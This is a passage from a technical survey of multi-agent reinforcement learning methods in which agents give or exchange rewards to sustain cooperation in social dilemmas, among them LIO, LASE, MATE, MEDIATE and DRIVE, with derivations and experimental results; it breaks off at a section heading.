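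Lupu and Precup also take two conditions for lasting reciprocal altruism from research on animals. Animals must have many chances to give, and they must be able to recognize cheaters that take without giving back. Harvest offers plenty of chances, but its agents look alike, so a giver cannot single out the cheaters. They kept the agents indistinguishable because learning a separate gifting policy for every other agent would not scale to large groups.

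A second difficulty is that, under the zero-sum rule, a gift lowers the giver's return $G_t$ immediately, while the benefit appears only after the recipient has learned from the gift, which usually takes many updates over several episodes. Since $G_t$ stops at the end of the episode, the giver's update includes the loss but misses most of the benefit, so it makes giving less likely even when giving would benefit the giver in the long run. Yang and colleagues make this argument with Escape Room, where learners with give-reward actions solved the game only in some runs.

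Results from repeated games in *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) fit this account. Kölle, Hager and colleagues trained agents that estimate the value of actions with simulated quantum circuits instead of neural networks. They ran each method 15 times, with gifts of 1 and a fixed budget of 10. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents using zero-sum gifting soon stopped giving and ended in mutual defection, as agents without gifts did. Gifting from a budget produced only brief periods of cooperation, while a fixed protocol for exchanging reward tokens led to mutual cooperation in more than 87% of rounds.

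In Kölle and colleagues' low-risk Stag Hunt, zero-sum agents did not learn to hunt even after seeing their partner cooperate. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that gifting helps little when the risk is low. Weak learners may also explain some of these failures, because the circuits did worse than an ordinary network when Kölle and colleagues tested them in Harvest.

### When nobody sees the gift

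Giving can disappear even when the agents' interests align and the giver loses nothing. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a small grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open. To get the larger reward, the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other. The gift is the key itself, and no reward is transferred. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether the other has used it and left it there.

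Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning algorithms, including several designed for cooperative groups. All nine ended up opening both doors less often than agents acting at random. Most of the group methods stopped dropping the key altogether. The agents did no better when told whether they held the key and whether their own door was open.

When each agent could also observe its own last action, the success rate of plain policy-gradient learners rose well above that of random play but remained erratic. These learners could now connect the shared reward with having dropped the key earlier. The other algorithms still failed with the same information. An agent can therefore fail to learn to give simply because it cannot tell which of its actions led to the later benefit.

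Malenfant and Richards then derived a correction to the policy gradient that accounts for how the shared reward depends on the other agent's changing policy. A version that used only the agent's own policy gave the steadiest results. Agents trained with LOLA reached a similar median success rate but learned less stably. The correction works only if an agent can tell the shared part of its reward from its individual part.

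### Tying gifts to behaviour

In other methods, agents agree on how to share reward before play begins. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (2023), two agents start each episode of Cleanup by choosing what share of their own reward to keep, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. The higher choice applies to both, and the rest of each agent's reward goes to the other. An agent therefore gives away reward only if its partner also offers to share, so neither can exploit the other by choosing to keep everything.

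The Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, where cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, shows why such a trade can work. If each player keeps a share $k$ of its own payoff and receives $1-k$ of the other's, cooperating changes its total by

$$-k + 2(1-k) = 2 - 3k$$

which is positive when $k$ is below two thirds. In the Cleanup experiment, one agent specialized in cleaning and the other in collecting apples, but their joint reward reached only about 11 and it was unclear whether it would stay there. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) proposes a simpler arrangement, in which players choose to donate part of their own rewards without acquiring a right to anyone else's.

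*History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI agents that delegate work to one another pay with virtual money, kept separate from the task reward. Each payment depends on what all the agents did together, and an agent's balance summarizes its past dealings. Other agents could use the balance to decide whether to accept a burdensome task from that agent.

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LASE, a zero-sum method in which an agent gives away fractions of its own reward based on what each recipient has just done. To set the fraction for another agent $j$, the agent estimates the value to itself of the actions all agents actually took. It then subtracts the average of the values it would have expected from each action $j$ might have taken, weighted by how likely it thinks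 each action was. It divides the difference by the gap between the highest and lowest of those values, and by the number of other agents. If the result is negative, it gives $j$ nothing.

With two players who can only cooperate or defect, the rule becomes very simple. If an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability $\hat\theta$, it gives

$$w = \begin{cases} 1 - \hat\theta & \text{if the partner cooperates} \\ 0 & \text{if the partner defects} \end{cases}$$

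Agents therefore give the most for cooperation they did not expect. An agent gives a tenth of its reward if it expected cooperation with probability 0.9, and four fifths if it expected cooperation with probability 0.2.

The same rule also explains why LASE stops short of full cooperation. In Kong and colleagues' repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.2 and the cooperator gets −0.2. Without gifts, cooperating therefore always lowers a player's reward by 0.2. If both players follow the LASE rule, cooperate with probability $\theta$ and predict each other correctly, Kong and colleagues' update equation gives a gain from cooperating of $1 - 1.2\theta$. This gain is positive until $\theta$ reaches five sixths, or about 83%. Above that, cooperation is so expected that the gifts no longer offset the 0.2 loss.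 The trained agents cooperated somewhat more often than this, about 93% of the time.

In one of Kong and colleagues' four-agent runs of Cleanup, a single LASE agent did all the cleaning. It earned nothing from the environment but received the largest share of the gifts. The group scored about 0.80 on the equality measure, compared with 0.50 for agents trained on the group's total reward, although those agents collected more in total. When Kong and colleagues placed one LASE agent among three scripted partners, it gave more to the one that always cleaned than to the one that only collected apples. Among three selfish learners, its gifts led one of them to start cleaning, which let the others collect apples.

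LASE avoids the feedback delay because its agents give according to a formula fixed by the designer, rather than using reinforcement learning to decide when to give. An agent learns only the estimates that go into the formula and how to act on the rewards that result. It therefore cannot stop giving when giving does not benefit it, or learn that a larger gift would change its partner's behaviour more. Kong and colleagues leave open what would happen if recipients could refuse a gift.

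## Learning what to pay by tracing the recipient's next update

Agents that learn to reward others by ordinary reinforcement learning tend to stop giving, partly because a reward benefits the giver only after the recipient has learned from it. To address this delay, Yang and colleagues designed Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO). A LIO agent calculates how the rewards it gave changed the recipient's latest policy update and how that change affected the LIO agent's own return, then adjusts the rewards it gives.

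LIO is only partly an alternative to gradient-based shaping, because it still differentiates through another agent's learning step, as LOLA does. The difference is that a LIO agent influences the other agent's learning through the rewards it gives, rather than through its actions in the game.

### The algorithm

Each LIO agent $i$ has two separate networks, an ordinary policy with parameters $\theta_i$ and an incentive function with parameters $\phi_i$. The incentive function takes in the agent's own observation and the actions that all the other agents have just chosen, and it outputs a reward for each of those agents. An agent cannot reward itself. Rewards range from zero to a cap, so agents cannot penalize one another through the incentive function. Yang and colleagues set the cap at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in Escape Room and Cleanup, high enough to outweigh what an agent loses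 by cooperating.

Let $r^{j}_{\phi_i}$ be the payment from agent $i$ to agent $j$. The recipient's total reward at time $t$ is its extrinsic reward plus everything the others pay it:

$$r^j_t = r^{j,\text{env}}_t + \sum_{i \neq j} r^{j}_{\phi_i}(o^i_t, a^{-i}_t)$$

Here $o^i_t$ is the giver's observation and $a^{-i}_t$ stands for the actions of everyone except the giver. Training repeats the following cycle:

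1. All agents play an episode with their current policies and incentive functions.
2. Each recipient updates its policy with the ordinary policy gradient. Its return $G^j_t$ now includes the payments:
$$\hat\theta_j = \theta_j + \beta \sum_{t} \nabla_{\theta_j} \log \pi_j(a^j_t \mid o^j_t)\; G^j_t$$
3. The agents play a second episode with the new policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase
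$$J^i = V_i(\hat\theta) - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{j \neq i} r^{j}_{\phi_i}(o^i_t, a^{-i}_t)$$
5. The new policies and incentive functions go into the next cycle.

$V_i(\hat\theta)$ is the giver's expected extrinsic return under the updated policies, estimated from the second episode. The last term is the total the giver paid in the first episode, multiplied by a cost coefficient $\alpha$. Payments the giver receives from others do not appear in $J^i$ and affect only the giver's policy.

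The gradient of the cost is easy to compute, since the agent knows its own incentive function. The gradient of the benefit has to pass through the recipients' learning, and the chain rule splits it into two factors:

$$\nabla_{\phi_i} V_i(\hat\theta) = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\nabla_{\phi_i} \hat\theta_j\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\hat\theta_j} V_i(\hat\theta)$$

The factor $\nabla_{\phi_i} \hat\theta_j$ measures how the recipient's new parameters would have differed if the giver had paid differently. It follows from the update in step 2:

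$$\nabla_{\phi_i} \hat\theta_j = \beta \sum_{t} \nabla_{\theta_j} \log \pi_j(a^j_t \mid o^j_t) \left(\nabla_{\phi_i} G^j_t\right)^{\top}$$

The payments are simply added into $G^j_t$, so its gradient is the discounted sum of the gradients of the payments from time $t$ onwards.

The factor $\nabla_{\hat\theta_j} V_i$ measures how the giver's return depends on the recipient's policy. It has the form of a policy gradient, but uses the recipient's action probabilities with the giver's return. The giver estimates it from the second episode. The product of the two factors raises the payment for an action if making that action more likely would have earned the giver more. Computation grows only linearly with the number of recipients.

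### How LIO differs from LOLA

Yang and colleagues give three differences between LIO and LOLA, one of which is that LIO trains the incentive function separately from the policy. This leaves the agent free to take any action in the game. In LOLA, the same parameters determine how the agent plays and how it shapes the other agent, so shaping can require the agent to play differently.

LOLA also uses a first-order expansion and drops the term for how agent 1's parameters change the effect of agent 2's learning step on agent 1's return. The corresponding term in LIO is exactly zero, but only because the rewards an agent gives are not deducted from its own extrinsic return. Changing those rewards therefore does not alter how a given change in the recipient's behaviour affects the giver's return.

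The remaining difference is that LOLA predicts the other agent's learning step before it happens, while LIO waits for the recipient to learn and measures the result in a fresh episode. Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters with a version of LIO that reused the first episode and corrected for the change in policies. The giver in this version earned clearly less than in standard LIO and gave more reward than it needed to.

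### The Prisoner's Dilemma with payments

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, player 2's expected payoff is $V_2 = -2 + 2\theta_1 - \theta_2$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the players' probabilities of cooperating. Suppose player 1 pays $x$ whenever player 2 cooperates. Player 2's payoff and its slope become

$$V_2 = -2 + 2\theta_1 - \theta_2 + x\,\theta_2, \qquad \frac{\partial V_2}{\partial \theta_2} = x - 1$$

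Any payment $x$ above 1 makes the slope positive, and player 2 learns to cooperate. Player 1's payoff rises by 2 when player 2 goes from certain defection to certain cooperation. If player 1 pays out of its own reward, it keeps $2 - x$ of that gain, so payments between 1 and 2 leave both players better off.

One such payment does not make player 1 cooperate, because player 1's own slope is still $-1$. For mutual cooperation, player 2 has to pay as well. If each player commits to handing over 1.5 whenever the other cooperates, the payoffs become:

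| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Defect** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other player does. The payment has this effect because it depends on the recipient's action and the giver commits to it in advance. A player that could decide whether to pay after the move would pay nothing, as in Wang and colleagues' one-shot analysis of gifting.

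LIO agents find such payments by gradient ascent. Let player 1 also be able to pay $d$ for defection. Ignoring discounting, player 2's update is

$$\hat\theta_2 = \theta_2 + \beta\,(x - d - 1)$$

Each unit of player 2's cooperation is worth 2 to player 1, so the gradient of player 1's return is $2\beta$ with respect to $x$ and $-2\beta$ with respect to $d$. The reward player 1 gives for cooperation therefore rises at a constant rate, and the reward it gives for defection falls at the same rate, whatever the players are doing. Once $x - d$ exceeds 1, player 2 starts to cooperate more. The same holds with the roles reversed, and Yang and colleagues use this to prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation.

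The proposition covers only exact gradients and a stateless game, in which a policy is a single probability and cannot react to earlier moves. The proof also leaves out the cost term. Without that term, a giver keeps raising its payment $x$ to the cap of 3, even though the cooperation it gets in return is worth only 2 to it. Yang and colleagues also set the cost coefficient to zero in their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments.

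In those experiments, the agents estimated gradients from sampled play and could see the previous round. Over 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible joint reward of −2 per round. But when a LIO agent was paired with an ordinary learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating and defected itself.

### Escape Room

In Escape Room, every agent could give rewards to other agents and receive rewards from them. At each step, the agents committed to their moves and disclosed them, and the incentive functions then set these rewards.

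Over 20 runs, LIO agents came close to the best possible totals of 9 for two agents and 8 for three. One agent learned to leave through the door and to reward the others for pulling the lever, while giving them almost nothing for other moves. The agents at the lever learned not to reward the one at the door, since doing so brought them no benefit. LIO also reached the best outcome with five agents when three were needed at the lever.

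Ordinary policy-gradient learners never solved the game. They stayed where they were or went straight for the door, and their total reward was negative. Learners with an added action for giving rewards succeeded only in some runs, whether the amount was fixed or freely chosen. LOLA agents with the same added action also succeeded only in some runs.

In an asymmetric version, only the first agent can use the door and only the second can pull the lever. When the second agent was an ordinary learner, a LOLA agent in the first role found the solution in 2 of 20 runs. A LIO agent in that role quickly brought the total reward close to 9, though the second agent itself ended slightly below zero because it kept pulling the lever even when the rewards it received from the first agent no longer offset its loss.

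Yang and colleagues also trained a giver with ordinary reinforcement learning but updated it less often. It held its giving policy fixed for many episodes while the other agent learned, then ran test episodes and learned only from their average reward. This giver also increased the total reward, though far more gradually than LIO. It did so without using derivatives of the other agent's learning, which suggests that ordinary give-reward learners fail because of the delay between giving a reward and the recipient changing its behavior. The method needs a recipient that learns quickly, and it applies only when one agent gives and the other receives.

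### Cleanup

In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues trained two agents on a seven-by-seven and a ten-by-ten map, with five runs of each method. One LIO agent stayed by the river and cleaned, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected far more apples than selfish learners or agents with inequity aversion, and nearly as many as a single controller trained to run both agents for their joint reward. The selfish learners also learned to clean, but both then left the river to compete for the apples.

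In addition to the image of the map, the incentive function received a signal showing which agents had just fired their cleaning beams, but it still had to learn to tell whether a beam had hit any waste. Yang and colleagues periodically tested the harvester's incentive function on three scripted agents. One cleaned successfully, one fired the beam but missed, and one moved around in the river without cleaning. After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, the harvester gave significantly larger rewards to the successful cleaner than to the one that missed.

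After 40,000 episodes this distinction had faded, and the harvester was rewarding failed cleaning attempts. Its real partner cleaned reliably by then, so training no longer supplied examples of failure. Yang and colleagues suggest that forgetting in the incentive function caused the change. In Escape Room, where the agents kept exploring at a higher rate, the rewards stayed accurate.

Exploration can disrupt a working arrangement, because an agent that is rewarded for the wrong action may change its behaviour. In one case, near episode 30,000, an agent that had been cleaning consistently stopped for a while. However, a LIO agent still needs occasional misbehaviour to keep its incentives accurate.

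### What LIO needs and leaves out

Basic LIO requires the recipients' policy parameters and gradients. Yang and colleagues also tested a decentralized version, in which each agent fits a model of the others' policies to their observed actions and differentiates through an imaginary update of that model. This version solved the two-agent and three-agent Escape Room games, but learned more slowly. The agent still has to know what the others observe, what rewards they get and that they learn by policy gradient. Yang and colleagues argue that any agent giving sensible incentives needs this information anyway. That claim seems too strong, because the slower giver in the asymmetric game learned to give incentives without modelling the recipient.

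A larger problem is that LIO doesn't deduct payments from the giver's reward. The term with $\alpha$ restrains the incentive function, but the policy's objective doesn't include the cost. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy should not bear this cost because it doesn't decide the payments. But this means that LIO payments create new reward, like Lupu and Precup's budgeted gifts, instead of transferring it from the giver to the recipient. Kong and colleagues object that this partly changes the nature of the original game.

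The coefficient is also difficult to set. The cost starts pushing payments towards zero as soon as training begins, before either side has learned what the payments can achieve. Payments vanish for good if $\alpha$ is too large, but agents may make payments that achieve nothing if it is zero. In Cleanup, $\alpha$ was 0.0001, so a payment of 2 lowered the giver's objective by only 0.0002, while an apple was worth 1. Payments did not inflate the reported apple totals, but the result does not show that a harvester could pay a cleaner out of its own apples.

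Recipients cannot refuse an incentive. It counts toward their return and changes their next update whether or not the change is good for them. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some incentives, depending on how it judges the giver. They also note that LIO accounts for only the recipient's next update, and propose differentiating through a longer sequence of updates.

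*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) adds that LIO must observe everything, including the actions of all other agents, and that cooperation under LIO breaks down when the game's rewards are rescaled.

### Making the giver pay

In *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Paid Incentives*, Sun, Pieroth and colleagues (2022) kept LIO's calculation but subtracted each payment from the giver's own reward. Raising the payment $x$ for cooperation makes the recipient cooperate more after its next update, but the giver now also loses more reward each time the recipient cooperates.

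In the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, Sun and colleagues' update changes $x$ in proportion to

$$\frac{2\beta}{1-\gamma} - \hat\theta_2$$

The fraction is the benefit to the giver of offering one more unit of payment, which raises the recipient's probability of cooperating by $\beta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\beta$ is the recipient's learning rate. Cooperation is worth 2 to the giver. The cost is $\hat\theta_2$, the recipient's updated probability of cooperating, since the giver pays only when the recipient cooperates. Raising the offer therefore costs the giver little while the recipient mostly defects and much more once it cooperates reliably, at which point the giver may start cutting the payment.

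Whether cooperation lasts depends on which term is larger when the recipient always cooperates. Let $R$ be the payoff for mutual cooperation and $S$ the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Sun and colleagues prove that two players with identical starting points reach lasting mutual cooperation if

$$\frac{\beta\,(R - S)}{1-\gamma} \geq 1$$

and that otherwise their probability of cooperating does not converge to 1. With the standard payoffs, $R - S$ is 2. At a discount factor of 0.99, the learning rate then has to be at least 0.005.

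Numerical runs on either side of this threshold agreed with the theorem. At a learning rate of 0.004, the fraction above is 0.8, so the payment falls whenever cooperation exceeds 80%. Cooperation falls whenever the payment is below 1, and the two kept oscillating. At 0.005, cooperation became permanent and the payment stayed at 2.5. At 0.006, the payment climbed to its cap of 3.

The condition comes more from LIO's short lookahead than from the game itself. A payment between 1 and 2 benefits both players however slowly the recipient learns. But a slow recipient changes little in a single update, so a giver that counts only that update undervalues the payment and lets it drop. At higher learning rates, the giver overvalues larger payments, because the formula still treats them as increasing cooperation even when the recipient already cooperates every time. Payments can therefore rise above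 the 2 that cooperation is worth. This does no harm in the symmetric game, because each player gets back what it pays.

Sun and colleagues' theorem does not cover players who start from different policies or payments. In one run with unequal starting payments and slightly different payoffs, the players' probability of cooperating settled below 1.

### Who pays when many benefit

With more than two agents, givers can free ride on one another. Suppose cleaning the river costs the cleaner 1 and is worth 0.4 to each of four harvesters. Together the harvesters gain 1.6, more than enough to compensate the cleaner, but none gains enough to do so alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. This is a second-order social dilemma about who will maintain the incentives meant to solve the original one.

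Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, use this problem to explain why learned incentives often fail to keep cooperation stable. They analyse a one-shot public goods game in which agents can contribute, defect, stay out, or contribute and also pay to punish defectors. An agent that punishes bears a cost $k$ for each defector, while an agent that only contributes benefits from the punishment for free. If $\theta_{j,D}$ is agent $j$'s probability of defecting, the gradient for punishing minus the gradient for merely contributing is

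$$-k \sum_{j \neq i} \theta_{j,D}$$

This is negative as long as anyone might defect. Learners therefore give up punishing first, and once punishment has gone, contributing collapses as well.

Dong and colleagues also tested LIO in Cleanup. It learned to cooperate within 2 million steps with three agents but was less effective in larger groups. To address this, their own method adds a training term that pushes agents with similar behaviour to give similar incentives, so that a harvester tends to reward cleaners if other harvesters do. With this term, five agents learned a stable division of labour in which three collected apples and rewarded the two that cleaned. Without it, their method did worse than every method they compared it with, including LIO, in Cleanup with five and with ten agents.

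The extra term solves the problem only if every designer includes it, because a harvester without it could stop giving incentives and still benefit from the clean river. The experiments also leave some doubt about whether LIO has the same problem. Dong and colleagues' agents learn incentives by estimating the long-run value of giving them, without tracing anyone's update, and the oscillating incentives in the paper's plots come from this method with the extra term removed, not from LIO.

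Yang and colleagues made LIO's incentive function count only the giver's extrinsic return, and another test by Dong and colleagues supports that choice. When the incentive part of each agent counted the rewards it received from others, the agents learned to exchange rewards constantly, whatever was happening in the game. LIO's objective does not directly encourage such exchanges.

LIO did worse in Kong and colleagues' retest than in the original experiments. It struggled in versions of Coin, Cleanup, the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift (where anyone can clear a snowdrift for everybody's benefit), with five runs per game, and the researchers had to set the scale of the rewards it gave by hand each time. They ran these tests to promote a competing method, and their Cleanup was harder because agents had to walk onto the waste to remove it. Still, LIO's near-optimal results have not carried over easily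 to other games and larger groups.

### A central planner with the same calculation

Using a single giver is one way to avoid free riding among givers. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) did this in matrix games before LIO. An outside planner rewards and punishes the players, choosing the amounts by anticipating their next parameter updates. In some games, cooperation survived after the planner was switched off, while others needed continued intervention, though the amounts decreased over time. Similarly, cooperation can sustain itself in the Stag Hunt but needs continued incentives in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

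*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to games played over many steps. Its method, MetaGrad, is LIO with a planner in place of the individual givers. The planner gives rewards to ordinary learners. After they update, it adjusts its incentive function to increase everyone's total reward. It still needs access to the learners' parameters and gradients, or fitted models of them.

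MetaGrad solved Escape Room with up to ten agents, whereas the original LIO experiments used at most five. After subtracting all payments, the total was about 26 with five agents and two needed at the lever, and about 40 with ten agents and five needed, which are the best possible results. In a two-agent game, the planner learned to pay the agent at the lever just over 1, barely enough to cover its loss, and to pay the agent at the door nothing. These results are stronger evidence of affordable payments than LIO's, because the reported totals are net of payments. During training, however, the planner still could not subtract a payment from the return it was learning from, because that return came from the next episode.

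A planner trained with ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the search for good settings. So putting a single agent in charge is not enough when the effects of payments are delayed.

Looking only one learning step ahead can favor incentives that do damage over many steps. This happened in a simulated economy where the planner set income taxes to maximize productivity multiplied by equality. In one run, it quickly raised this score by taxing skilled workers heavily, and the score peaked around episode 1,300. The workers then learned that earning more no longer benefited them, and productivity fell to its lowest point near episode 8,900. Productivity recovered after the planner changed the taxes.

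### Payments without tracing a learning step

*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) aims for similar results with less computation. Players pay each other according to a rule based on the payoff table. Calculating a payment to a neighbour takes one subtraction after looking up the lowest payoff the payer could have got from its dealings with that neighbour, given the payer's own action. A player that deviates from the prescribed strategy forfeits the payments it would have received. Two standard learning algorithms reached higher total payoffs with these payments than without them. With 256 players, the payments added about 5% to the running time. The reduction in computation depends on knowing the payoffs in advance, which is impossible in environments like Cleanup.

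Ordinary learners can sometimes learn what to pay without tracing the recipient's next update, at least in a simple game. Lu and colleagues, whose *History Matters* proposes virtual money for AI agents that delegate work, trained two independent learners in a small game where they take turns. Without transfers, neither agent cooperated. With transfers, they cooperated fully after 5,000 episodes, and the second agent paid the first one unit on each of the first agent's turns.

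In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) trace influence through reputation instead of payment. In their game, a donor gives up reward to benefit a recipient, who then publishes a rating of the donor that later partners can see. The learner fits models of the other agents' policies from public observations, then differentiates through the chain from its action to its rating, to how later partners treat it, and finally to its own reward. It reached 99% of the reward available under full cooperation, the same as when it had access to the others' true policies. Four methods that learned from sampled returns ended up treating every partner the same way.

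This agrees with the Escape Room results, in which agents that learned from sampled returns also struggled to connect what they gave with what they later got back. But the other agents in Lin and colleagues' experiments follow fixed policies, so the gradient passes through how they behave, not how they learn. This means the learner needs no assumption about anyone's learning rule, but the experiments do not show whether the method works when the other agents' policies also change.

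## Reciprocal exchange of rewards by fixed rules

Like LASE, the protocols MATE and DRIVE fix the payment rule in advance, so agents do not have to learn what to pay. LASE's gifts go one way, but MATE and DRIVE use a two-way exchange in which an agent that is doing well contacts its neighbours, and their answers raise or lower its reward. Neither method needs another agent's parameters or a model of how it learns, but both need the agents to follow the protocol.

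### MATE: a token and an answer

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) describe MATE, or Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange, in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. All tokens have the same fixed value $x$. After each step of the game, the agents do the following:

1. Each agent checks whether it is doing at least as well as it expected. It computes
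$$r_t + \gamma V(\text{next situation}) - V(\text{current situation})$$
where $V$ is its own learned estimate of future return. It passes if the result is zero or more.
2. An agent that passes sends a token worth $x$ to every neighbour, for instance every agent it can see.
3. An agent that receives a token repeats the check with the token added to its reward. It answers $+x$ if it now passes and $-x$ if it still fails.
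4. Each agent learns from the reward
$$\hat r_i = r_i + \max(\text{tokens received}) + \min(\text{answers received})$$

Because of the minimum, one dissatisfied neighbour is enough to turn the answer into a penalty. Phan and colleagues chose the minimum over a sum so that a satisfied majority could not outweigh an agent that was being harmed.

"Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange" compares its protocol, MATE, to tit-for-tat, since an agent starts by sending a positive reward, answers harm with an immediate penalty and does not keep punishing afterwards. But tit-for-tat requires a player to recognize defection, which is hard in a game like Harvest, while a MATE agent only has to notice that it is doing worse than expected.

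As with LIO, nobody pays for the tokens, so they add new reward to the game.

### MATE in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. Player 1 gets 0, passes the check and sends a token. Player 2 has −3 from the game and $-3 + x$ with the token. If that is still below what it expected, it answers $-x$, which leaves player 1 with $-x$. If both cooperate, each gains a token and a positive answer. Altmann and colleagues, who developed DRIVE, summarize MATE's effect in a payoff table, which for the standard payoffs becomes:

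| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 + 2x, −1 + 2x | −3 + x, −x |
| **Defect** | −x, −3 + x | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator once $x$ exceeds one third, and against a defector once $x$ exceeds 1. The token therefore has to be at least 1, the value Phan and colleagues used. At exactly 1, a player facing a defector gets −2 either way and has no reason to prefer either action.

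The table also assumes that two defectors exchange nothing, which the check does not guarantee. An agent that expects −2 and gets −2 scores zero, which counts as a pass. Phan and colleagues chose this rule so that agents in a good arrangement would keep rewarding each other, but it also lets two settled defectors reward each other. Once the tokens have raised the defectors' expectations, they start to fail the check and the exchange stops. The payoffs therefore shift as the agents' estimates change, and the table describes an idealized case.

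The evidence that MATE works is mainly experimental. In 20 runs of the repeated game, MATE pairs came close to full cooperation. A simpler version of the check, which compares the current reward with the average so far, led to mutual defection. Phan and colleagues attribute its weaker results to the fact that it cannot account for later consequences.

### Agreeing on the size of the token

The payoff table sets only a minimum for the token, but in larger games a token can also be too big. Phan and colleagues tried five values in four-player Coin, and only a token of 1 produced high cooperation. With larger tokens, a single agent often used them to get the others to move away so that it could collect the coin alone. In Harvest with twelve agents, any value from 0.5 to 2 worked well. At 4, most agents stood near each other exchanging tokens because this earned more reward than picking apples.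 Only agents with no neighbours in view still harvested, and they did so greedily.

In *MEDIATE*, Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024) let the agents work out the token's value themselves. They first tested whether agents need to use the same value. In two-player Coin, cooperation was highest when both agents used 1 or both used 2. It was lower when one used 1 and the other 2, and it fell further as the gap widened. An agent with a large token strongly influences a partner whose own token is too small to influence it back.

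MEDIATE therefore has two parts. Each agent starts with a token of 0.1 and adjusts it after every ten episodes by

$$0.1 \times \frac{\text{change in its typical value estimate}}{\text{previous typical value estimate}} \times |\text{lowest reward seen}|$$

If an agent's typical estimate goes from 20 to 22 and its lowest reward so far is −2, the token rises by 0.02. The token cannot fall below zero. This rule is meant to tie the token to the scale of the game's rewards.

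The agents then average their tokens without revealing them. Each agent splits its token into random shares that add up to the token, keeps one share and sends one to each of the others. Every agent adds up the shares it holds and announces the total. The totals add up to the sum of all tokens, and dividing that sum by the number of agents gives the common value. With only two agents the tokens don't stay private, since each agent can work out the other's token from the average and its own.

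The averaging matters most in large groups. If agents in six-player Coin ignored colour, about one in six of the coins they took would be their own colour. Agents that adjusted their tokens without averaging them took their own colour only 18% of the time. With averaging, the share was 41% or 50%, depending on whether each agent continued from its own token or from the common one, though results varied widely between runs. When the researchers scaled down the rewards in two-player Coin, MEDIATE agents took their own colour at least 93% of the time, compared with 69% for MATE agents, whose token was still set to 1.

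Automatically chosen tokens do not always improve on fixed ones. In Kölle and colleagues' repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, MEDIATE agents settled on tokens of about 0.7 and cooperated in 73–83% of rounds, somewhat less often than MATE agents with a fixed token of 1.

### DRIVE: answering with a difference in reward

DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange) has no token to set. Agents exchange the differences between their rewards:

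1. An agent runs the same check as in MATE. If it passes, it sends its current reward $u_i$ to its neighbours as a request.
2. A neighbour $j$ subtracts this number from its own average reward in the current round of training, $\bar u_j$, and replies with
$$\Delta_{ij} = \bar u_j - u_i$$
The reply is negative if the requester has just earned more than the neighbour usually does.
3. With two agents, each then learns from
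$$u_i^{\text{DRIVE}} = u_i + \Delta_{ij} - \Delta_{ji}$$
Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the reply the agent received and $\Delta_{ji}$ the reply it sent. A reply that nobody sent counts as zero.

With more neighbours, the agent uses the lowest reply it received and the lowest it sent, so the worst-off neighbour sets the penalty however large the group is. In a two-agent game, one agent gains whatever the other loses, so DRIVE creates no new reward.

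Suppose player 1 keeps defecting while player 2 keeps cooperating. Player 1 gets 0 and sends it as a request. Player 2's average has fallen to −3, so it replies $-3 - 0 = -3$. Player 1 ends up with $0 - 3 = -3$ and player 2 with $-3 + 3 = 0$. The two have swapped payoffs. When both players do the same thing, their rewards are equal and the difference is zero:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
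|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
| **Defect** | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating now pays −1 instead of −3 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −2 against a defector, so it dominates.

The full swap happens only if the exploitation is persistent. If both players have been cooperating and player 1 defects once, player 2's average is still about −1, so it replies with −1. Player 1 ends up with −1, the same as if it had cooperated, while player 2 bears the loss and gets −2. A single defection therefore gains player 1 nothing, but it is not punished either, and the penalty grows only as the victim's average falls. Altmann and colleagues chose the average because comparing single rewards would let one unlucky step trigger a large transfer.

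When only agent $i$ sends a request, its own earnings cancel out as a side effect, leaving a reward of $u_i + \bar u_j - u_i = \bar u_j$, its neighbour's average. This gives the agent a reason to care about its neighbour, but the cancellation is the same whether the agent earned more by exploiting its neighbour or by being better at the game.

### What the theorems establish

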